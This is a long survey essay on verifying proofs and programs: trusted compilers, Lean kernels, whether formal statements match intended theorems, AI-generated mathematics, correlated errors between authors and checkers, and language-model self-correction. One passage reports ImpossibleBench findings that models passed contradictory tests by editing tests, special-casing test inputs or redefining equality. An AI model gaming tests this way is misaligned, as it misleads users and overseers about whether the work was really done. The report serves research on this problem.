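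1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *X*, will usually have different machine code from *A*, because *T* translates programs differently, but it should behave as *s* describes.
2. Compile *s* with *X* to produce another compiler, *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* has no hidden flaw, then *A* and *X* both do what *s* describes, so they must produce the same output when they compile *s*. *A* produces a copy of itself, so *Y* must be identical to *A*. If *A* has a hidden flaw and *T* does not insert a matching one, *X* and *Y* are both free of the flaw, and *Y* differs from *A*.

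*T* can be slow and can even contain flaws, as long as they don't affect this compilation. To go undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a planted flaw, which the comparison exposed. The method shows only that the machine code matches the source code. To check the source code itself, people can read it and prove things about it.

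*The Industrialization of Noise* applies Thompson's argument to Lean and calls it inescapable. The paper is right that trusting a Lean proof involves trusting the operating system and the compiler that built the kernel. But its list of what must be trusted also includes the software that turns a language model's output into text. That software doesn't need to be trusted, because if it garbles a proof, the kernel checks the garbled version. Running checkers built with different compilers on different machines also makes it harder for one hidden flaw to affect every result.

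CakeML addresses the problem with a proof. Kumar (2016) describes a verified CakeML compiler that can compile itself. The CakeML group did this compilation inside HOL4, which produced a theorem about the resulting machine code. No earlier compiler translated the code, so none could have hidden anything in it. HOL4 itself, however, relies on an ordinary compiler.

### What is left to trust

CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists what users still have to trust after this kind of verification. The formal definitions of the logic and the input format have to be right, and so does the mathematical model of the processor. HOL4's logic, its kernel and the computer it runs on also have to work. Users don't have to trust the CakeML compiler, its memory management or its arithmetic on large numbers, because the proof covers them. Two of Lean's faults in 2026 were in memory management and large-number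 arithmetic.

Every such list includes the logic itself, but for some statements we need to trust only that it is consistent. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) considers statements that every number passes some mechanical check, such as Goldbach's conjecture. If such a statement were false, some number would fail the check, and Lean's logic could prove this by calculation. If the logic also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent. So if the logic is consistent, any statement of this kind that it proves is true. Other statements need the stronger assumption that the logic is sound.

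A checker that has verified itself, or that another prover has verified, therefore leaves fewer and smaller things to trust, but it always leaves some. *Metamath Zero* acknowledges that "a theorem prover that proves it is correct is a type of circular proof". But other people can examine the proof with other checkers, unlike the word of Reid's honest man. Harrison thought that mistakes in specifications and models were more likely than bugs in provers, and work on the kernel won't catch those mistakes.

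## Whether the right thing was proved

A program that always returns an empty list meets a sorting specification that requires only ordered output. This is easy to prove, because a list is out of order only if some item comes before a smaller one, and the empty list has no items. A sound proof checker can accept this proof, and a million random tests that check only the order of the output will also find nothing wrong.

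The missing requirement is that the output must contain the same items as the input, and adding it takes some care. The table shows four versions of the specification, all of which require ordered output, and three outputs a program might give for the input 3, 1, 4, 1.

| Further requirement | Empty list | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | accept | accept |
| Every output item occurs in the input | accept | accept | accept |
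| Every output item occurs in the input, and every input item in the output | reject | accept | accept |
| Every number occurs as often in the output as in the input | reject | reject | accept |

Only the last version describes sorting. The one above it lets a program drop repeats, though it sounds like it requires "the same items". All four accept the right answer, so we can tell them apart only by giving them wrong answers.

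A specification can also require too much. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean lets people write the statement but will reject any attempt to prove it, so they may notice this kind of mistake when their proofs fail. The mistake about sorting is harder to notice because it makes the proof easier.

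### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, with reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two.

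Lean was never used to check the proofs containing this error. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the Xena Project notes that the three withdrawn ones did not. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had announced formal versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selective catalog of the papers, quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A proof checker would normally catch a wrong sign, because the steps that depend on it would no longer follow. But one error led to all three withdrawals, so they are weak evidence of how many of the other unchecked papers are wrong.

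Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38, or 13%, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The Xena Project calls this corollary an impressive achievement and points out that OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. Still, a reader who sees a famous conjecture in a paper with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole result.

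A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. In the papers, OpenAI also claims infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof does not establish.

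### What people still have to read

The Xena Project recommends asking four questions about Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them all:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, though they may have to be large. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile it, and refusing to vouch for it until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

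Checking whether the right thing was proved takes someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean. They can skip the proof, but they have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. If Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contains the definitions, this may mean reading only a few lines. But a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

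The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions needed to state the theorem, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the regular families. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The author considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

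A proof that every finite simple group is on the list is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and should have no proof. But a definition that let in too many groups would only weaken the theorem, and the proof could still succeed. Someone still has to read the definitions for mistakes of this kind.

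### A proof of the official problem

A formal statement can match the official wording of a problem and still miss what people wanted to know. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning they allow infinite speeds. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether this could happen. Its official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, has an option that lets an outside force act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a carefully contrived one.

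Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no such force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre said at the time that the prize problem was settled but the main problem was not. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without the force.

OpenAI's proof met its specification, so it contained nothing a proof checker would reject. The people who objected knew why they had wanted the problem solved.

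### A proof of the theorem but not of the paper

OpenAI published both a written proof and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result. It is natural to assume that the code confirms the written argument, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that it does not. They begin with a much simpler theorem, that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p*(*x*) is 1. Nor is *x* − 1 nonnegative there. They asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument as a Lean proof, and it produced a valid proof by working out the roots correctly. The right factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in which neither factor can be negative when *x* ≥ −1.

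The model was asked to translate a flawed argument into Lean, but it repaired the argument instead. Lean's acceptance of the new proof establishes the theorem, but the original argument is still wrong.

The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. At one point, the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, which makes it weaker. The two bounds come from summing different infinite series. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a substantially different argument.

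Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other paper, even though the Lean code shows that its theorem is correct. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up, but not for one who wants to use the paper's four-derivative bound in other work, because Lean has not checked that bound.

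### Machines that compare statements

Reading definitions is slow, so it would help if machines could do it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the prose can be ambiguous and resolving the ambiguities can be arbitrarily hard. Like Turing's theorem, their claim is about a method that would work in every case, and it leaves open how well a machine does on ordinary papers. ChatGPT-6 found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in under four minutes, but the prompt had named the lemma and expressed concern about its translation, so this doesn't show that the model would have found the problem without that help.

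Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI, ran a broader check of its claims about the 26 Lean files it cites. Six kernels accepted all the files, and AI agents then compared every claim about them with the Lean statements and definitions. The agents found 13 claims that went further than what was proved in the files, which the site corrected, and 20 other discrepancies, which were left for later. In most of those 20, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page discussed what the definition was meant to represent, a small version of the gap between model and world that Smith described. The audit shows that agents can find such mismatches, but nobody measured how many they missed.

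Measuring that requires statements that experts have already judged for faithfulness. *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested a trained checker by having it pick the faithful formal statement from several candidates. It succeeded 99% of the time on one collection but only 66% on miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. GPT-4 scored 64% on miniF2F. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date, but the difference between the two collections shows that an error rate measured on easier material may not hold on harder material.

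The human-written statements in miniF2F also had mistakes. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Huajian Xin reported a theorem with the wrong premise. It should have assumed that 3*n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. A small slip in such a premise can make the theorem worthless. Swapping the 2 and the 11, for instance, would make the theorem assume that 3*n* leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 2. This is impossible, so any conclusion would follow, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

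In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) paired models that translate problems into Lean with models that prove them. The best pair solved only about 36% of the problems, although published success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proving suggested about 67%. The researchers then compared all the formal and informal statements, and traced much of the shortfall to mismatches between the two versions of more than half the problems.

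Human experts are an imperfect standard. In *ReForm* (2025), Guoxin Chen and colleagues had experts annotate 859 formal statements and reported that even statements written by human experts had errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of cases. A machine reader can be useful even if it makes mistakes, especially if it points to the exact words and code that don't match, since a person can then check that one point.

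### Bugs in verified software

Software faces the same difficulty, and it also has to work with hardware, users and other programs that the proof may not cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified systems. These systems run on several computers and are supposed to give consistent answers even when some of the computers fail. The group found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

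They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that sends messages over the network or stores data on disk. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools. The proofs relied on assumptions about these parts that were false.

The proof of the C compiler CompCert did prevent the kind of mistake it covered, and testing was most useful for what the proof left out. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs and compared how different compilers translated them. They found more than 325 bugs over three years. The early bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code were in its unverified parts. After the developers fixed them, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code.

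AI systems now write verified software too. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the test suite and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. How much this guarantees depends on what "correct" means. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing its output gives back the original file. But a program that copies the file without making it smaller also meets this specification, so users need separate evidence that the program compresses.

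A more recent example is con-leche, a checker for Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents it as the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and its proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, assuming set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel that would let it accept a proof of a contradiction.

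Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so it is not consistent merely because it rejects every proof. The compiler and the software that runs alongside the program could still have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both languages' compilers or supporting software, so checking a proof with both programs protects well against such bugs.

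### Specifications and tests written by models

In these projects, people could compare the specification with what they wanted. But if a model writes both the program and its specification, a weak specification makes its job easier. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models write specifications, using 189 programming tasks in Lean. For each task, a model had to produce code, a specification and a proof that the code met the specification. The specifications were tested on whether they accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones, a test that would catch the faulty sorting specification above.

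OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but an adequate specification for only 51.0%. It proved its code correct for 3.6%. Models have since become far better at proving things in Lean, as the mathematics of autumn 2026 shows, so the 3.6% figure is long out of date. But better proving does not by itself produce better specifications, and it may make a poor one harder to notice because the model will have less trouble finding a proof.

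*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard. For each of 161 problems, a model must write a specification and then prove it equivalent to a human-written one that it did not see when writing its own. Such a proof rules out every difference between the two, including those that a set of tests would miss. But the method needs a good specification to compare with, so it can be used to evaluate models but not to check the specifications they write for new problems.

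Most programmers rely on tests instead of formal specifications, and tests can be too weak in the same way. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined changes that AI systems had made to fix reported bugs in real software. The SWE-bench benchmark counts a bug as fixed if the changed program passes certain tests. The study found that 7.8% of the changes counted as correct failed other tests that the software's developers had written.

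They also had a language model write new tests to look for differences between the AI's fix and the developers' own. In 29.6% of the cases that had passed the tests written by people, the two fixes behaved differently. A difference isn't always a mistake, since the bug report may allow several solutions. They inspected a sample of these cases by hand and judged 28.6% of the AI's fixes in it to be certainly wrong.

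*HardTests* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also found that models can improve on existing tests. It used a language model to write tests for competitive programming problems, including inputs designed to expose plausible solutions that were wrong or too slow. Among AI-written programs that passed these tests, the share that were correct was 11.3 percentage points higher than with existing tests, and up to 40 points higher on harder problems. The model could write new tests because the problems came with solutions already known to be correct, which supplied the right output for each new input.

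A model that can see or edit the tests can also pass them without doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing tests to contradict the written description of the task. One version changes a single expected answer slightly, for example from 5 to 6. Any program that passes the changed tests must therefore violate the description.

GPT-5 passed 76% of such impossible tasks based on SWE-bench. Models edited the tests, wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass, or changed what it meant for two values to be equal. When the researchers hid the tests, the cheating almost disappeared. Letting models read the tests but not change them prevented the edits and gave models some feedback, but they could still write code for the particular cases they had seen.

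## Whether a checker shares the mistakes of what it checks

A model that makes a mistake about a task when it writes a program may make the same mistake when it writes the tests, and the incorrect program will then pass. The usual remedy is to test with a different program. How much this helps depends on how often the model and the tester make mistakes on the same cases.

Suppose an author and a checker are each wrong in 1 case in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the checker misses 1 in 100 of the author's mistakes, so a mistake gets past both in 1 case in 10,000. If the checker shares half of the author's mistakes, one gets past both in 1 case in 200, which is 50 times as often. In 10,000 cases, we would expect:

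| | Independent mistakes | Half shared |
|---|---|---|
| Author wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Author wrong, checker approves | 1 | 50 |
| Author right, checker objects | 99 | 50 |

Both checkers are wrong in 100 cases, so measuring their accuracy would not distinguish them. A checker that was wrong ten times as often, but independently of the author, would miss only 10 of the author's 100 mistakes, although it would also reject 990 correct answers.

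An author and a checker can make mistakes on the same cases even if neither influences the other. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and the author and the checker each get half of the hard cases wrong, at random, and every easy case right. Each is then wrong in 1 case in 100, and both are wrong in a quarter of the hard cases, or 1 case in 200.

Whether a checker shares the mistakes of what it checks matters a great deal if the checker can approve wrong answers. A sound checker, such as one that uses a certificate, never does, so it doesn't matter who or what produced the answer.

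### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The standard argument for its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

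Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

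Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Even programs written in different states failed on the same inputs. One of the California programs failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall, but it failed on all 323 inputs that one of the Virginia programs failed on. If their failures had been independent, we would expect less than one shared failure.

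About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program's 231 included all 37 of those. Other shared faults rarely caused failures on the same input. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result after rounding, but this made programs fail together only eight times.

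### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. They said the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, the task was too small to allow much diversity, and a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes such a process, with rules for isolating the teams and explicit requirements for diversity. In one UCLA experiment, six teams had written a program in six languages, and only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

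Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. Counting identical faults does not test it, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A later NASA experiment used 20 programs from four universities and a method much like UCLA's. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

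Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument about independence, but they never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average. A majority vote among three failed on about 40, which made failures about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1, making failures several hundred times rarer. The experiment used one short program written by students, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall would be for other software.

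### The same program, written by AI

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five AI coding agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times. If they had failed independently, this would have been expected about 115 times.

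The most common mistake was in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is much smaller when the points are nearly in a line. Using another company's agent often didn't help. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

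Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, so much of the benefit comes from outvoting that program. Voting does not remove the shared mistake in geometry when two of the three programs make it.

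None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed on any of the million inputs. In a vote, two faulty programs would still have overruled one of the 11. A system that raises an alarm whenever its programs disagree would have caught the mistake, but it would also stop more often. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus control system that works this way, with two programs and a backup procedure for when they differ.

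### Models judging their own work and others'

A language model may miss more of its own mistakes than of another model's. *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a large difference. It tested how one model, QwQ 32B, judged flawed reasoning about logic puzzles, such as working out who sits next to whom. QwQ 32B flagged 44.1% of the flawed solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1, but only 17.3% of its own. It approved 45.2% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67.7% of its own, and ran out of space before reaching a verdict on the rest.

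But the two sets of solutions were not matched. QwQ's own flawed solutions were for puzzles it had just failed to solve, whereas DeepSeek-R1's probably included some for puzzles QwQ could have solved. The gap may therefore come from the puzzles' difficulty rather than from which model wrote the solutions. The experiment also did not include DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, which would have shown whether the pattern reverses.

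The difficulty of the errors matters too, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve recent problems from mathematics competitions, and mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. Each model then judged the steps in its own and the others' solutions. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so at least some of Gemini's errors were hard to spot, and a blind spot for its own work may not fully explain why Gemini missed them. All three models found errors easiest to catch in the solutions by Claude, the weakest solver. With only three models, all since overtaken, the experiment cannot precisely separate the effect of a model checking its own work from differences in how hard the errors were to catch.

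Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a much larger experiment, *Verification Mirage*, from May 2026, to separate them. They tested six small open models on questions about medical images from five collections. Every model judged every wrong answer from all six, in a new session and without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments. The statistical analysis accounted for some models approving more answers in general, and for some models' wrong answers being more convincing to all six.

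All six models still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, a tendency known as own-error dependence. The odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. If a model accepted half of a set of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 70% of comparable wrong answers of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

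This is the best evidence here that authorship itself matters, but the models were small and the subject was unusually difficult for them. In a separate comparison, false acceptances were 22 to 34 percentage points more common on medical images than on general ones. The odds ratios may differ considerably for stronger models or for tasks like programming.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on a wider range of tasks, nine in all, from Sudoku to factual questions. By the measure of gain described earlier, checking helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when it judged answers from a different family of models. They also compared how 12 of the models worded their solutions, and found that a model accepted more wrong answers from models whose wording was closer to its own.

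Training in step-by-step reasoning made models better at judging answers from other model families but worse at judging their own. One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model is less likely to find the errors that remain. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families.

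Some of the advantage of checking across families may come from differences in the models' strength, though. A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, and the models it checks in other families are often weaker and may make more obvious mistakes.

### Blind spots and favoritism

A model might accept its own errors because it lacks the knowledge or skill to see them, or because it favors text that resembles its own. Only the first cause would make it accept the same error from someone else.

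Jin and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by including right answers. They reasoned that if models simply favored their own text, the preference should be equally strong for right and wrong answers. On average it was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but that average depends heavily on one model, Gemma 4, which had a difference of 26 points. The other five averaged 3.3 points. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main experiment, favored its own right answers about as much as its wrong ones.

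A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results will usually reach the same answer as before. It will therefore tend to accept its own answers, right or wrong, regardless of how they are written. So even a preference for its own right answers doesn't show that a model favors its own text.

Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of blind spots. They took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same model answer each question again in a new session. It got only 8.3% right, and in 75.7% of cases it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. Favoritism cannot explain this, because the model could not see its first answer.

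The models in Tsui's experiment corrected planted errors less often in their own answers than in a user's message, so they also favor their own text, or at least treat text differently depending on where it appears. But they missed nearly all of the errors they had made on their own, even when these were presented as a user's. Removing the signs of authorship therefore helps models catch some errors, but not those they miss regardless of who appears to have written them.

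### Different models, new sessions and outside tools

A new session removes the earlier reasoning that might lead a model to repeat itself, but it doesn't change what the model knows or can see. Jin and colleagues found own-error dependence in new sessions. Asking the same judge again doesn't help much either. When Halder and colleagues had QwQ reconsider flawed reasoning it had approved, it reversed its verdict in only 4.4% of cases, though it ran out of space in about half of them.

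A new session is more useful if the model has a narrower question to answer. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model produces a rival answer and turns the disagreement into a specific question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. A new session then answers that question without seeing either answer. This reduced the false acceptance rate to 39.5%, from 58.9% with the best existing method they tried. But the average of the model's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers was still only 61%, compared with 50% for a checker that rejects everything.

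Using a different model as the checker usually reduces shared mistakes, and the results of Lu and colleagues suggest choosing one whose solutions look different from those of the model being checked. The coding experiment shows that choosing a model from a different company is not enough to avoid shared mistakes. Models learn from much of the same text, and some problems lead almost everyone to make the same mistake, as the students' programs showed before language models existed.

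Outside information can help more directly if it settles the question. Jin and colleagues asked five models to check claims about whether a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Without help, 48% of attempts were correct. Giving the models the region's position along the irrelevant axis did not improve accuracy, but giving them its position along the relevant axis raised it to 57%. A short program that compared the relevant position with the middle of the image would have been right every time.

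An outside tool such as a calculator or a compiler has the advantage that its mistakes, if any, have little to do with the model's. But someone still has to decide what the tool should check. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who design tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. A model that omits the case of a 180-degree angle from a program will probably omit it from the tests too, however reliably the computer runs them.

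## Whether language models find and repair their own mistakes

Suppose a model is asked to divide 12 boxes of 24 pencils equally among 9 classes. It writes that 12 × 24 = 278, so each class gets about 30.9 pencils. To correct itself, the model must detect that something is wrong, perhaps because the answer should be a whole number. It must then locate the error in the multiplication and repair it, which gives 288 pencils, or 32 for each class. A model can fail at any of these steps, and it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Many experiments report only a model's accuracy before and after a review, which doesn't show which step failed.

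### The 2023 result

By 2023, several groups had reported that language models did much better after reviewing their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that some of the best-known gains depended on outside help. In those experiments, a model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and answered again. A program compared each answer with the right one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

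A procedure like this never turns a right answer into a wrong one, and it shows the model which answers are wrong. CommonSenseQA offers five choices per question, so someone who got 75.8% right and then guessed among the remaining choices on the questions they missed, up to twice each, would reach about 88%. Most of the gain therefore required no ability to review answers.

Huang and colleagues then let the models decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA had fallen to 41.8%, and GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. Every model they tested scored lower after review on every set of questions. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong choices often look relevant, so asking a model to look for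 problems may push it to switch to one of them.

Other gains came from unfair comparisons. In a constrained writing task, earlier researchers had raised a model's score from 44.0 to 67.0 through self-correction, but their review instructions described the task more fully than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put those details into the original request, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

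In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi and colleagues surveyed experiments on self-correction. They found that it worked when models received reliable outside feedback or had been trained for it on a large scale. Merely asking a model to review its answer had not been shown to work, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes reliable error detection as the condition that recurs throughout the survey.

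### When a second attempt helps

The models in the 2023 experiments are long obsolete, and later ones sometimes gain a lot from a second attempt. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and counted how many answers each revision repaired and how many it broke. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

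change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

Two of Zhang's cases show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model gained 25.5 percentage points even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones but lost 1.1 points, because it started with 89% of its answers right and had few wrong ones to correct. At 90% accuracy, review helps only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. A stronger model can therefore lose accuracy from review as good as that which helps a weaker model. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task.

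The smaller model's gain is suspiciously large, however. Zhang recorded an initial score of only 17.4%, but the same model solved about 82% of the GSM8K problems in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The low score probably reflects how Zhang's setup obtained or read the model's first answers, rather than the model's ability to do arithmetic. Such measurement problems are common, according to *The Calibration Floor*, which found that in models of up to 12 billion parameters, most of the apparent effect of self-correction came from changes in whether a grading program could read the answer.

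Tie and colleagues built a benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare self-correction methods across several models. In one method, Self-Refine, a model criticizes its answer and rewrites it. On average, this added 5 percentage points on GSM8K and 22 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the models averaged only 18.6% on GPQA before revision, while guessing among its usual four choices would have scored about 25%, so some of the gain may again have come from the form of the answers.

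Outside information made some methods much more reliable. Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 19 points without external tools and raised it by 3 points with them. Tie and colleagues also found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and answered questions about its own response, it corrected 41% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. When it also searched for evidence, it corrected 47% of the wrong answers and made 4.5% of the right ones wrong. By Zhang's formula, this self-questioning helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below about 84% without a search, or about 91% with one.

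Tie and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length, which already check their work as they go, gained little from an added review.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied the three abilities separately in eight open models. Each model wrote its reasoning one short step at a time. If the answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, discarded everything from there on and resumed from the last good step.

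When the researchers identified which answers were wrong, gains were 15% to 31%, depending on the model. If the model cut its reasoning before the first mistake, the new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as when the mistake remained. Larger models located mistakes more accurately, at least when judged against a panel of three Claude models.

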